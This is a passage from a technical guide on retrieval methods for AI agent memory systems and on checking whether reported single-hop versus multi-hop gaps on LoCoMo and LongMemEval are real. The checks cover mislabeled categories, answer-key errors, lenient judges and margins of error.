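| HippoRAG | Qwen3-235B | 84.8% | 68.8% |
| LiCoMemory | Qwen3-8B | 53.5% | 52.2% |
| LiCoMemory | Qwen3-235B | 81.4% | 80.1% |

The first column of scores comes from a useful extra condition, in which the agent still has to use its memory system but the store contains only evidence, so it can't retrieve anything irrelevant. HippoRAG's fall of 16 to 20 points must come from the added sessions. The scores don't show whether those sessions pushed evidence out of the retrieved passages or distracted the reader.

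LiCoMemory with Qwen3-8B looks stable only because it did badly from the start. It made more than two calls on 37% of questions even before any sessions were added. With a limit of five calls, its score with 400 added sessions rises to 63.1%, above HippoRAG's. A fixed call limit may especially lower scores on chain questions, which can take several searches.

The agent model can also change how the same memory system fails. With Mem0 and 400 added sessions, Qwen3-8B usually stopped within two calls and gave a wrong answer, while Qwen3-32B went over the limit on 84% of questions. An accuracy score would not distinguish an agent that stops too early from one that keeps searching.

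These results mostly concern single-hop questions, because the average question had only 1.2 evidence sessions. Shao and colleagues also used 282 LoCoMo questions, probably the multi-hop category, which has exactly that number. On these questions, adding 400 sessions lowered scores by only 0.7 to 3.2 points. A LoCoMo conversation averages 27 sessions, so most of the added ones must have come from elsewhere. They would rarely mention the same two speakers, which would make them easier to ignore than more sessions between those speakers.

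## Choosing a search method for scattered evidence

When the logs show that an agent is missing evidence, the best fix depends on how the evidence is scattered. Most changes to the search also change what else the reader gets, so a method can find more evidence and still produce worse answers.

### One search with a fixed top-k

A single-hop question needs only one passage to rank well in a single search, so more elaborate methods have little to improve. For a collecting question, raising k is the easiest thing to try.

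The best number of passages to retrieve (k) depends on the model reading them. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied k on LongMemEval in *MemMachine*, a paper on their company's memory system of the same name. With GPT-5 as the reader, accuracy rose from 87.0% with 20 passages to 91.2% with 30, then fell to 89.0% with 50. With GPT-5-mini, it improved slightly, from 92.2% with 20 passages to 93.0% with 100. On LoCoMo, Yan, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *AdaMem* a large gain from 5 passages to 10 and hardly any from 10 to 15.

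Many systems add a reranking step, in which a model called a cross-encoder processes the question and a passage together and scores how well they match. This is slower than comparing two precomputed vectors, so systems use the cross-encoder only on a shortlist. In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, removing this step from a plain search lowered the MemoryAgentBench score by 3.9 points. With any k from 5 to 60, the score stayed within 1.3 points of the result at the default of 15, but it fell by 11.7 points at a k of 1 and by 14.6 at a k of 120.

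### Splitting the question into parts

MemMachine has an optional search agent, in which a language model chooses whether to search for each question directly, split it, or search in a chain. If it splits the question, it writes two to six sub-questions, searches for them at the same time and pools the results. The reranker then scores each passage against all the queries joined together, so a passage that matches only one part can still rank well.

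Splitting suits questions that name their parts. For the instruments question, the model has to guess likely instruments.

An agent with a word-search tool can guess likely words, for example by searching for "guitar", "piano" and "drum" in one pattern. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of search with embedding search on 116 LongMemEval questions. When the search results went straight into the model's context, word search scored higher in all ten combinations of model and agent software. Claude Opus 4.6, running in the researchers' own software, scored 93.1% with word search and 83.6% with embedding search.

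That result is less clear than it looks because the researchers' software began every question with 15 passages from an embedding search, even in the word-search condition. In a second experiment with the same model and full histories, the order reversed, with embedding search scoring 92.2% and word search 89.7%.

Questions with scattered evidence were still hard when the agent chose its own search words. With word search, four of the five models were least accurate on multi-session questions. Opus got 83.9% of them right, compared with 100% of questions about what the assistant had said.

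### Searching again after reading the first results

Wang and colleagues call the difficulty with chain questions the "late binding problem", because the right query for a later step depends on an earlier answer. MemMachine's chain search runs for up to three rounds. After each one, a language model judges whether the evidence is sufficient. If not, it rewrites the query, using only names that appear in the retrieved passages. These are the results with GPT-5-mini as the reader:

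| Benchmark | Direct search | Search agent |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 90.5% | 90.2% |
| HotpotQA, hard questions | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| WikiMultiHop, all passages pooled and shuffled | 87.4% | 92.6% |

The agent helped on the two document benchmarks, where many questions form chains, but not on LoCoMo. Wang and colleagues say this is because most LoCoMo questions are single-hop. But a five-point gain on the 282 multi-hop questions would still have raised the overall score by almost a point, unless losses on other questions offset it. Another likely reason is that many of LoCoMo's multi-hop questions aren't chains.

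Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA*, trained a small language model to write the next query. Their system, MERA, keeps a record of verified evidence and past queries, and the small model uses it to decide what is still missing. In training, the main reward for a query is

x × [1 + p(1 − x)],

where x is the share of the missing evidence that the query finds and p is the share of all the evidence found earlier. Suppose the system has found two of the four instruments and the next query finds a third. Then x and p are both 0.5, and the reward is 0.625. A query that returns only the first two again earns nothing.

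On LoCoMo, evidence recall rose from 55.5% after the first round to 80.5% by the end, in an average of 2.2 rounds. On LongMemEval-S, it rose from 84.9% to 98.9%.

One of MERA's logged searches shows how this can work for a collecting question. A user asks which social media platform brought the most new followers over the past month. The first round finds that the user's Twitter follower count rose from 420 to 540 and that Facebook stayed at about 800, so an agent that stopped there would answer "Twitter". The third round finds that the user gained about 200 followers on TikTok, making TikTok the right answer.

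Nothing in the verified evidence had pointed to TikTok. The third round repeated a general query from the second, word for word. MERA skips passages it has already viewed, so the repeated query probably reached further down the ranking. For collecting questions, some of the benefit of repeated search may come simply from looking at more passages.

On LongMemEval-S, training MERA's query writer raised accuracy by 29.5 points on multi-session questions, 21.4 on questions about facts the user had stated in one session, and 19.1 on temporal questions. The trained and untrained versions both searched repeatedly, so these figures measure the benefit of training, not of repeated search. The test had only 101 questions, of which about 27 would be multi-session if the sample had the same mix of question types as the full benchmark. In a comparison on LoCoMo using keyword search, no category changed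 by more than 1.5 points.

MemRetriever, the search agent by Jiang and colleagues, does have a single-search comparison, though only with overall scores for the memory benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Measure | Single search | MemRetriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | All evidence in the top five | 66.3% | 75.0% |
| LoCoMo | Answers judged correct | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| LongMemEval | All evidence in the top five | 84.0% | 82.6% |
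| LongMemEval | Answers judged correct | 77.2% | 81.9% |

On LongMemEval, answers improved even though slightly fewer evidence sets were complete, so more complete evidence can't explain the gain. MemRetriever also scores the passages it collects and discards the less useful ones, which may have left the reader model with fewer distracting passages.

More rounds of search don't always help. Yan and colleagues tried one, two and three rounds on LoCoMo and got the best answers with two. They suggest that one round often misses evidence, while a third adds repetitive or loosely related passages. On REALTALK, most of the evidence found by EviCover's extra rounds never reached the reader. In tests by Deng and colleagues, IRCoT, an older repeated-search method, scored 62.3% on LoCoMo, while a single search scored 67.0%. IRCoT searched with BM25, which may partly explain its lower score.

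### Graphs of people and events

A graph stores links between items, so the agent can find a passage that doesn't resemble the question by following a link from one that does. In AdaMem, the memory system by Yan and colleagues, the links connect messages, topics, facts and personal attributes. A search starts from the items that best match the question and spreads outwards. If item u has score s(u), a linked item v gets

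s(v) = s(u) × w × 0.85,

where w depends on the type of link. A link between consecutive events has a weight of 0.70, so the next event gets about 60% of the first one's score, and the event after that gets about 35%.

AdaMem usually uses embedding search for simple "who" and "where" questions, while words such as "when", "why" and "before" trigger a graph search. "How" is also a trigger word, so a question asking how many instruments there are could start a graph search even though nothing links one instrument to the next.

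With GPT-4.1-mini, AdaMem and LangMem, the next-best system in the comparison, both scored an F1 of 44.8 on LoCoMo's single-hop questions. AdaMem led by only 1.3 points on multi-hop questions but 13.3 on temporal ones. The two systems differ in many ways, so AdaMem's lead can't all be attributed to its graph. Removing the graph lowered AdaMem's overall F1 from 44.7 to 42.6.

Other results for graphs are mixed. When Bao and colleagues added graph links to plain search, the MemoryAgentBench score fell from 48.3% to 42.5%. Most of that loss was on contradictory facts, and the accurate-retrieval score fell by only 2.4 points. After the question arrives, MERA builds a small graph from evidence it has verified. Replacing this graph with a flat list lowered accuracy by 14.4 points on LoCoMo and 16.2 on LongMemEval-S. This also removed other records of the search, so the figures overstate the links'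 contribution.

A graph built in advance is only useful if it contains the right links. If the system never linked "my dentist" to "Dr Okafor", following links won't connect them. Repeated search doesn't depend on existing links, because each new query can search the whole history.

### Facts extracted when the history is stored

When Wu and colleagues stored extracted facts in place of the original text, LongMemEval accuracy fell overall but rose on multi-session questions.

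The instruments question suggests why. An embedding search can easily miss a guitar mentioned in a message about something else, just as it can miss Sweden in Caroline's turn about the necklace. A fact such as "The user owns a Yamaha FG800 acoustic guitar" is much closer to the question. Facts in this form are also short, so more of them fit in the reader's input, and the reader can easily compare them and spot duplicates.

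The cost is lost detail, such as how long the user has had the guitar. Many systems also record little of what the assistant said. Bao and colleagues compiled LongMemEval-S scores with GPT-4.1-mini as the reader:

| System | Assistant's statements | User's preferences | Multi-session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search over the original text | 98.2% | 100.0% | 77.7% |
| EMem | 82.1% | 46.7% | 82.1% |
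| Memora | 78.6% | 83.3% | 78.2% |
| Mem0 | 26.8% | 90.0% | 63.2% |

EMem, which stores event records, did best on multi-session questions and worst on preferences, but its scores exclude the benchmark's unanswerable questions. On the same 121 answerable multi-session questions, plain search scored 76.3%, or 78.8% with a different embedding model and reranker, so EMem led by four to seven questions. Mem0's low score shows that short facts don't help with scattered evidence if the system fails to extract or find the right ones.

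A system can also search extracted facts but read the original text. Wu and colleagues got better results when they added these facts to the search key and kept the original round as the value. In their design, the fact about the guitar helps the search, and the reader still receives the detail that the user has owned it for about eight years.

Extraction systems often try to keep their facts current by updating or deleting old ones. Bao and colleagues found that only 1.9% of Mem0's decisions about what to store on LoCoMo changed or deleted existing text. When they made Mem0 only add facts, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 69.4%, and from 63.2% to 64.7% on multi-hop questions. LoCoMo has no question category for changed facts, so this is weak evidence against updating in general.

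### Plain search over the original text

To see how much all this machinery adds, Bao and colleagues built a deliberately simple system called RAW-RAG. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means searching for text and then answering from it.) It works in four steps:

1. It cuts the history into pieces of 256 tokens, each overlapping the next by 32, and computes a vector for each. No language model rewrites anything.
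2. It compares the question with every piece and keeps the 128 closest.
3. A cross-encoder reranks those pieces and keeps the best 15.
4. The system usually expands each piece to the complete turns it came from and passes them to the reader.

On LoCoMo, this came out ahead of all twelve memory systems in the comparison. The table shows some of them, with GPT-4.1-mini as the reader:

| System | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Overall |
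|---|---|---|---|
| RAW-RAG | 96.8% | 92.3% | 93.7% |
| EverMemOS | 96.7% | 91.8% | 93.1% |
| MemMachine | 95.1% | 88.3% | 91.7% |
| Memora | 91.8% | 78.7% | 86.3% |
| EMem | 89.7% | 79.0% | 84.2% |
| Mem0 | 69.0% | 61.7% | 64.2% |

RAW-RAG beats EverMemOS by about one multi-hop question out of 282, so the two are effectively tied. The lead grew to 2.8 points when RAW-RAG used the same embedding model and reranker as EverMemOS. Many of the scores for rival systems come from earlier papers rather than new runs.

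The scores also depend on the prompts and the judge. In ContextFact's tests, GPT-4.1-mini scored 85.5% on LoCoMo's multi-hop questions when given only the sessions that contained the evidence. RAW-RAG scored 92.3% with the same model, even though its search could miss evidence. Better retrieval is unlikely to explain all of that difference.

Plain search looked much worse in earlier papers, partly because researchers tested weak versions of it. Bao and colleagues reviewed 14 papers and found that several searched in large blocks, returned very few passages or skipped reranking. With GPT-4o-mini as the reader, plain search scored 30.2% on LoCoMo in one paper and 61.0% in another. The version that scored 61.0% returned only two passages, too few for many multi-hop questions. RAW-RAG scored 85.8% with the same reader when limited to similarly short answers.

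RAW-RAG ranked first among the memory systems in six of seven combinations of benchmark and reader, spanning four benchmarks. On LongMemEval-S, it led Memora by only 0.1 percentage points, 87.5% to 87.4%. MemMachine won the remaining comparison, on MEME with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by 44.7% to 43.2%, but reading the full history scored higher than both systems, at 63.2%.

Replacing the original text with short extracted facts lowered RAW-RAG's MemoryAgentBench score from 48.3% to 28.7%. Much of the loss came from tasks where the agent learns from examples in the conversation, because short facts can break up those examples. On accurate retrieval, the ability closest to answering questions about past chats, the score fell from 67.9% to 57.3%.

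### Coverage, utilization and path coverage

Bao and colleagues explain these results with coverage (C), or how often the passages contain enough evidence, and utilization (U), or how often the reader then answers correctly. Apart from differences in how benchmarks weight their tasks,

accuracy = C × U + the share of questions answered correctly without enough evidence.

On MemoryAgentBench, RAW-RAG had the highest coverage, at 45.3%, while the other systems ranged from 19.1% to 40.0%. Utilization varied much less, from 80.0% to 89.7%, and RAW-RAG was in the middle at 84.4%. Its advantage therefore came from supplying enough evidence more often, not from supplying passages that were easier to use.

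On MEME, RAW-RAG's higher coverage didn't fully make up for its lower utilization. Multiplying its two rates gives 56.3% of all questions, while MemMachine reached 58.2% with 70.4% coverage and 82.7% utilization. Both systems keep the original conversation, so comparing them provides little evidence about whether to extract facts.

Path coverage is a stricter test because retrieved passages can contain the right value without showing why it is right. In MEME's tendinitis example, a passage mentioning Crysthene Pool contains the answer, but the full path also includes both rules and the news of the recovery. For questions that track successive values, the path must include the order of those values.

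The test used MEME's tracking and cascade questions:

| System | Right value retrieved | Full path retrieved | Full path, when the value was retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAW-RAG | 90.5% | 56.4% | 62.3% |
| MemMachine | 84.9% | 48.1% | 56.7% |
| EMem | 76.5% | 37.9% | 49.5% |
| Mem0 | 81.1% | 38.6% | 47.7% |
| MemU | 59.1% | 5.7% | 9.6% |

MemU and Mem0 often found the value without the facts that made it current. Original text has an advantage because speakers often give a fact and its reason together. But RAW-RAG still answered only about 4% of cascades correctly. Most of the full paths it retrieved were probably for tracking questions, where it scored 78% to 87%.

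### What structured memory gives in return for its cost

Extraction and graphs require most of their work before anyone asks a question. Bao and colleagues timed several systems on ten MEME histories and 110 questions, leaving out the time to write answers:

| System | Seconds to store the histories | Seconds to search for all questions |
|---|---|---|
| RAW-RAG | 50 | 256 |
| EMem | 1,082 | 480 |
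| MemOS | 2,592 | 178 |
| Mem0 | 4,025 | 118 |
| EverMemOS | 8,218 | 1,084 |

Mem0 searches about twice as fast as RAW-RAG, so at these rates it would recover the time spent on storage after roughly 320 questions per history. For a conversation of nearly a million tokens, storage took RAW-RAG 20 minutes, MemOS more than three hours and Memora 27 hours.

Plain search also gives the reader more to process. RAW-RAG's passages averaged about 11,400 tokens per LongMemEval question. Cutting them to under 5,000 tokens raised its overall score from 87.5% to 89.2% in a new run, but lowered its multi-session score from 77.7% to 74.9%. The multi-session drop is small for 133 questions, but a tester who looked only at the overall score would miss it.

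Repeated search shifts computation to when the question is asked. MERA used about 17,400 tokens and 48 seconds per LongMemEval question, and it also extracts facts in advance. In MemMachine, deciding how to search takes about 1,200 tokens per question. A chain search brings the total to about 5,700, so using one for every simple lookup would waste tokens.

Structured memory is clearly more accurate on some tests. On MEME's aggregation questions, EMem scored 36% with both readers tested, while RAW-RAG scored 19% and 21%. On LongMemEval's questions about changed facts, Memora scored 97.4% and RAW-RAG 91.0%. On PersonaMem-v2, which tests whether answers suit a particular user, EverMemOS scored 53.3% and RAW-RAG 49.6%. EverMemOS keeps a profile of the user, which can bring together traits that no single passage states.

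### A guide by question and length of history

These are starting points for a tester to check against the agent's own questions. The evidence is strongest for histories of up to about 100,000 tokens. At a million tokens, Bao and colleagues measured only storage time, so the last column is partly extrapolated.

| Question | Up to about 35,000 tokens | About 100,000 tokens | A million tokens or more |
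|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | Full history | One reranked search | One reranked search |
| Count or list | Full history | One reranked search with a larger k, then a second search for missed items | Short facts for searching, linked to the original text |
| Chain | Full history | Two or three rounds of search | Two or three rounds of search |
| Changed value | Full history, in date order | Reranked search, with the passages in date order | A further search for later mentions |
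| Judgement about a person | Full history | Full history if cost allows, otherwise a profile with supporting episodes | A profile with supporting episodes |

For the first column, the full history is a sensible default only if the reader handles it well. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much better with MEME's full histories than with any memory system, but GPT-4o-mini scored 29.3% with the full histories and 39.3% with RAW-RAG. A weaker reader may need search even when the whole history fits in its context window.

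If an agent gets all these kinds of question, a tester can start with plain search and reranking, then look at the questions for which the search missed some of the evidence. If the missing passages rank just below the cutoff, a larger k may be enough. If they appear only after a search for a name found in another passage, the agent needs to search repeatedly. If they rank poorly because the relevant remark is buried in a message about something else, adding short facts to the search keys is worth trying before replacing the original text.

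## Checking whether a reported gap is real

A lower multi-hop score doesn't always mean that an agent struggles with scattered evidence. Faulty questions, swapped category names, wrong reference answers, a lenient judge or chance can create a gap, hide one or reverse it. The order of the checks below matters because a margin of error isn't useful for a category that contains the wrong questions.

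### Does each question need all its evidence?

HotpotQA's crowd workers wrote each question from two paragraphs, but readers don't always need both to answer it. For example, the opening paragraph of Thom Yorke's Wikipedia article gives both his date of birth and his role in Radiohead, so it is enough to answer the question about when the band's singer was born.

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019), Min, Wallace and colleagues measured how often multi-hop questions can be answered without combining paragraphs. They built a model that reads each paragraph separately, so it can't combine information from two. It reached an F1 of 67 on HotpotQA, about as good as the best multi-hop models of the time. People who lacked one of the necessary paragraphs could still answer more than 80% of the questions. For some questions, the answer had to be of such a specific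 type that only one paragraph contained a candidate. For others, one paragraph repeated the fact that the other was supposed to supply. Chen and Durrett reached a similar conclusion the same year with models that score each sentence on its own.

Trivedi and colleagues built the MuSiQue dataset to prevent models from answering multi-hop questions without combining evidence. They joined two single-hop questions only if the answer to the first was a name needed to understand the second. They then hid that name in the second question and dropped the pair if a model could still answer that question. They also chose distractor paragraphs that could plausibly answer the question with the name hidden. A model limited to one paragraph scored about 30 F1 points lower on MuSiQue than on earlier datasets.

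For conversations, a tester can reuse ConvoMem's check, which requires the reader to answer correctly when given all the evidence, and to fail when given none of it or when any one item is missing. A question with n evidence items takes n + 2 runs.

Removing the remark about the drum set changes the answer to the instruments question from four to three, so that question passes. The bird-species question fails if its evidence set contains both totals, because removing the older one still leaves 32, the right answer. That question is multi-hop under the session rule, even though one passage is enough to answer it.

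Shortcuts like these usually make multi-hop questions look easier, which shrinks the reported gap. A tester can report scores separately for questions that pass the check and questions that fail it. Repeating the removals with the full history also helps, because if the reader still answers correctly, the history may contain an unmarked copy of the removed fact. The strongest available reader is best for these checks, since a weaker one may miss a shortcut.

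### Do the category names match the questions?

A well-known set of LoCoMo results appears to have the wrong category names. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, the paper that introduced that memory system, reported four category scores and an overall score of 66.88. The overall score should be the average of the category scores, weighted by the number of questions:

overall = Σ (category score × questions in category) / 1,540

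With LoCoMo's standard counts, this gives 62.14. It gives 66.88 only if three of the names have moved:

| Heading in the paper | Score | Questions under that name in LoCoMo | Questions that fit the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 67.13 | 841 | 282 |
| Multi-hop | 51.15 | 282 | 96 |
| Open-domain | 72.93 | 96 | 841 |
| Temporal | 55.51 | 321 | 321 |
| Weighted average | | 62.14 | 66.88 |

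Four scores can be matched to four counts in 24 ways, and only this one gives 66.88. The same match reproduces the overall scores of all six systems in the paper's table to within 0.01, so a typing error in one row can't explain the mismatch. The scores printed as "single-hop" therefore almost certainly belong to the multi-hop questions, and those printed as "multi-hop" to the open-domain questions.

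A fork of Mem0's evaluation code supports the same conclusion. The fork, *Locomo Benchmark for Various Memory Backends*, comes from Memobase, which makes another memory system. Its output labels the 282 questions "single_hop", the 96 "multi_hop" and the 841 "open_domain". Memobase could have added those labels itself, since a sample output in the same document has none, but they match the arithmetic exactly.

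An older result, which two papers label differently, provides separate evidence. *TEM* (2026), a paper on tracking changes in memory, takes the A-Mem system's F1 of 44.65 from the A-Mem paper and lists it as single-hop. The table by Chhikara and colleagues lists the same score under "open-domain".

Correcting the names makes every gap in the table smaller:

| System, judge score | Gap as printed | Gap with corrected names |
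|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 16.0 | 5.8 |
| Mem0 with a graph | 18.5 | 10.0 |
| LangMem | 14.3 | 8.9 |
| Zep | 20.4 | 14.9 |
| A-Mem | 20.9 | 14.3 |
| ChatGPT's memory | 20.9 | −1.5 |

It also changes one of the paper's conclusions. Chhikara and colleagues wrote that adding a graph slightly lowered single-hop scores, but on the 841 questions labeled single-hop in LoCoMo, the graph raised the score from 72.93 to 75.71.

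Later papers copied the row under the standard headings. *TEM* lists Mem0's 67.13 as single-hop, in the same column as A-Mem's 44.65, so the scores in that column come from different questions as well as different measures. The main table in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* also includes the row, and Mem0 is the only system among its GPT-4o-mini results that scores higher on open-domain questions than on single-hop ones. In a rerun that Bao and colleagues cite, Mem0 scored higher on single-hop questions (65.5) than on open-domain ones (37.5), as is usual. They noticed that the published scores average 62.14 rather than 66.88, but kept both figures because the judgements for individual questions weren't available.

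Another row in Memobase's document seems to have its category labels mixed up in a different way. It lists corrected scores from Zep, a rival company, as 74.11 for single-hop, 66.04 for multi-hop, 67.71 for open-domain and 79.79 for temporal, with an overall score of 75.14. The four scores fit the order of LoCoMo's category codes 1 to 4, which is multi-hop, temporal, open-domain and single-hop. With those labels, the weighted average is 75.13 and every score corresponds to a whole number of questions. For example, 74.11% of the 282 multi-hop questions is 209, but 74.11% of the 841 single-hop questions would be 623.3. On this reading, Zep's gap between single-hop and multi-hop is 5.7 points.

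The names still cause confusion. *ATANT v1.1* (Tanguturi, 2026) criticises how researchers use LoCoMo's labels, but calls the 282 questions "single-hop factual recall". *Memori* (2026) assigns the names correctly but counts 830 single-hop questions instead of 841.

Before using a published gap, a tester can recompute the weighted average and, for a single run, check that each score corresponds to a whole number of questions. A tester with access to the data can check most reliably by counting how many questions in each category have evidence in more than one session. If most of the "single-hop" questions do, the category names are wrong.

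### Is the answer key right?

Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) checked the reference answers to the 1,540 questions that most papers use and found 99 errors (6.4%) that would affect scores. An agent that answered every question correctly should therefore score about 93.6%.

One reference answer in LoCoMo names a Ferrari 488 GTB. In the conversation, the speaker says only "this beauty", and the photo's caption mentions a red sports car. The model name appears only in the text used to search for the photo, and memory systems don't receive that text. In another case, a speaker says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, but the answer key gives a Sunday. Another 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker, so an agent that keeps track of who said what will contradict the key.

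A separate audit suggests a similar error rate. For *LazyMem* (2026), three experts checked the judge's decisions on 314 LoCoMo questions and found that 19 of the reference answers (6%) were wrong.

Some systems now score at or above 93.6%. RAW-RAG, the plain search described in the previous section, reached 93.70% and 94.55% in two set-ups, and Zep's *How Do You Test Agent Memory?* lists 94.7% for its own product. If the audit is right, at most 1,441 answers can be both true and marked correct. A score of 94.55% means 1,456 answers were marked correct, so at least 15 of them must be to questions with a faulty key.

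A high score on the questions with wrong answer keys deserves a look. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) treats a model's agreement with wrong labels as a possible sign that it has seen or been tuned to the benchmark. But such a score doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because a lenient judge may accept a true answer that differs from the key in one detail, and some of the 99 errors may be debatable.

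Errors in the answer key distort the gap when they are more common in one category than the other. Suppose the key is wrong for 10% of multi-hop questions and 5% of single-hop questions. A perfect agent would then show a 5-point gap. Lists and counts are especially prone to these errors because the annotator, like the agent, has to find every item. If the annotator missed one guitar, an agent that includes it is marked wrong.

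Errors also spread because, as Land and Bikel note, later benchmarks often copy labels without checking them. Penfield Labs found that one successor to LoCoMo kept all 1,540 questions unchanged. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) mentions several reports of similar errors in LongMemEval.

The adversarial questions need a separate check because, as Tanguturi reports, 444 of the 446 have an empty reference answer. A matching script in Mem0's code marks any answer to such a question as wrong, so its adversarial scores don't distinguish an agent that correctly declines from one that invents an answer.

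A tester should correct or remove faulty questions before calculating the gap, and score every system on the same revised set. Removing only the faulty questions that a favoured system got wrong would bias the results toward that system. If checking every question is too much work, checking a random sample from each category will at least show whether faulty questions are more common in one category than another.

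### Does the judge require the whole answer?

A lenient judge can make a collecting question much easier. Suppose the reference answer is a list of four items, and an agent has a 60% chance of finding each one independently. Its chance of credit is 13% if the judge requires all four items, 48% if it requires three and 97% if it requires just one. On a single-hop question, the same agent's chance would be 60%. The multi-hop question is therefore easier than the single-hop one under the most lenient rule, because finding any one of four passages is enough.

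*LoCoMo — Hebb Mind vs mem0*, by the developers of the memory system Hebb Mind, describes such a rule in Mem0's newer judge prompt. The prompt accepts an answer with at least one correct item from the reference list, and it accepts dates up to 14 days off. The developers marked the same answers twice with the same judge model. Accuracy was 73.8% with their own prompt, which allows at most one missing item, and 77.9% with Mem0's.

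A rise of 4.1 points means about 63 more questions were marked correct. If all of them were multi-hop, the multi-hop score would have risen by 22 points. Hebb Mind's page gives category scores only for the lenient prompt, so the effect on the gap is unknown.

The rule may help explain an odd result from May 2026, when Mem0 (2026) listed a higher score for multi-hop questions (95.4) than for single-hop ones (94.6). The page's category scores also fail the weighted-average check. Weighted by LoCoMo's question counts, they average about 93.5, but the overall score on the page is 92.5, and no reassignment of the category names makes the two match.

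"Mem0's judge prompt" can mean two different texts, so it is important to read the one in the code that produced the scores. The version in the 2025 paper has no rule about lists. It tells the judge to be generous and accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer". Bao and colleagues reused this wording for consistency with earlier results, so RAW-RAG's scores also come from a generous judge.

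Penfield Labs tested how lenient the judge, GPT-4o-mini, is by writing a deliberately wrong answer to each of the 1,540 questions. The judge rejected about 89% of answers with specific errors, such as a wrong name or date. But it accepted 62.81% of vague answers that were on the right topic and gave no details. An agent that finds the right conversation but not the fact could well give such an answer.

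Penfield Labs goes too far in concluding that score differences below 63% can't be interpreted. The figure is the acceptance rate for answers designed to fool the judge, and real agents may rarely give them. On ordinary answers, judges can do much better:

- In *EvalMem* (2026), GPT-5-mini agreed with human markers on 96.7% of 120 answers from three benchmarks. Switching to GPT-4o moved LoCoMo scores by at most 0.6 points and left the ranking of seven systems unchanged.
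- In *A-TMA* (2026), a Llama 3.3 judge could also mark answers as partly correct. It agreed with a human on 93% of answers when "correct" and "partly correct" counted as one mark, but on only 72% of LoCoMo answers when the marks were separate. Many of the disagreements were about relative dates, or answers with the main fact but without a necessary detail.

These results are compatible because most answers are plainly right or wrong, and judges mark those well. Judges are less reliable on incomplete answers, which are the typical failure on questions that require collecting several pieces of evidence. Poor marking of the multi-hop category can therefore occur even when the overall agreement rate is high.

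Judges with similar error rates can also err in opposite directions. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian memory benchmark, compared two judges, POLLUX and DeepSeek-R1, with human marking. Among errors that changed a right-or-wrong verdict, 64% of POLLUX's were too harsh, while 77% of DeepSeek-R1's were too generous.

A tester can measure the judge's leniency by writing three inadequate versions of each list in the answer key and counting how many the judge accepts. One version leaves out an item, one gives only a single item, and one only mentions the topic. The same leniency would undermine the evidence-removal check, since a list with one item missing would still pass. Reporting the average share of items named alongside the share of complete lists makes the result depend less on how strict the judge is.

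### Is the gap larger than chance?

If an agent has accuracy p on n independent questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The table gives this margin, in percentage points, for four category sizes. The last column allows for questions that share a conversation.

| Questions | Example | At 50% accuracy | At 90% accuracy | At 50%, shared conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
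| 841 | LoCoMo, single-hop | ±3.4 | ±2.0 | ±5.5 |
| 282 | LoCoMo, multi-hop | ±5.8 | ±3.5 | ±7.3 |
| 108 | REALTALK, judgements | ±9.4 | ±5.7 | ±10.3 |
| 30 | EngramaBench, cross-area | ±17.9 | ±10.7 | ±18.8 |

The formula is unreliable for small samples with very high or low scores. For 27 correct answers out of 30, the Wilson interval, a better method, gives a range of 74% to 97%.

The margin for a gap is larger than the margin for either score. If the two scores have margins m₁ and m₂, the margin for their difference is √(m₁² + m₂²). With the corrected names, Mem0's 2025 scores are 72.9 ± 3.0 on single-hop questions and 67.1 ± 5.5 on multi-hop ones. The gap is 5.8 ± 6.3 points, so it could be zero. With the names as printed, the gap appeared to be 16.0 ± 6.6 points, a range that excludes zero.

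Chhikara and colleagues report a much smaller uncertainty of ±0.65 for the 67.13. That figure is the standard deviation over ten runs on the same questions, so it measures how much the answers and the judge vary from run to run, but not how much the score would change with a different set of questions.

Independence is the weak point of the formula, because LoCoMo's questions share only ten conversations, and one mishandled conversation can cause many errors. This increases the margin by a factor of

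√(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of questions per conversation and ρ is the correlation between results for two questions about the same conversation. The last column of the table uses an illustrative ρ of 0.02. Even this small value raises the margin for the 841 single-hop questions by more than 60%, because each conversation has about 84 of them. Writing more questions about the same ten conversations would help less and less. New conversations would help more.

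For the gap itself, some of this error cancels out, since a conversation that is hard for a system may lower both scores. A simple way to take account of this is to calculate the gap separately for each conversation. With ten conversations, the 95% margin for the average gap is

2.26 × s / √10,

where s is the standard deviation of the ten gaps. The multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96 because ten values give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the gaps vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin is about 7 points.

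When two systems answer the same questions, the gap between their scores depends only on the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose there are 20 of these among 282 multi-hop questions, and the first system is right on 13 and the second on 7. The first leads by 2.1 points, but the margin of error is about 3.1 points, even before allowing for questions that share a conversation. This method doesn't apply to the gap between single-hop and multi-hop scores, because those come from different questions.

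### What a report of the gap should contain

Penfield Labs asks for the storage method, embedding model, answering prompt, judge model, judge prompt, number of runs and standard deviation. A report on single-hop and multi-hop accuracy needs some further details:

- The number of questions in each category, the rule that sorted them, and their IDs. It should also give the number that passed the evidence-removal check, with collecting and chain questions counted separately.
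- Both scores as well as the difference, for the system's own retrieval, the full history and the evidence alone. The complete-set rate belongs next to them.
- A list of the reference answers that the testers corrected or removed.
- The exact judge prompt, with the share of incomplete lists that the judge accepted.
- The number of passages or tokens that reached the reader. Mem0's *Memory Evaluation* gives a default of 200 memories per question, far more than the 10 or 15 passages in many other tests.
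- Who ran each system. Chhikara and colleagues gave Zep 65.99% on LoCoMo. Zep reported 75.14% in *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* and blamed the lower score on mistakes in how its rival had set up speakers and timestamps. Hebb Mind's developers cite an audit that put Zep at 58.44%.
- A margin of error for the gap, calculated across conversations.
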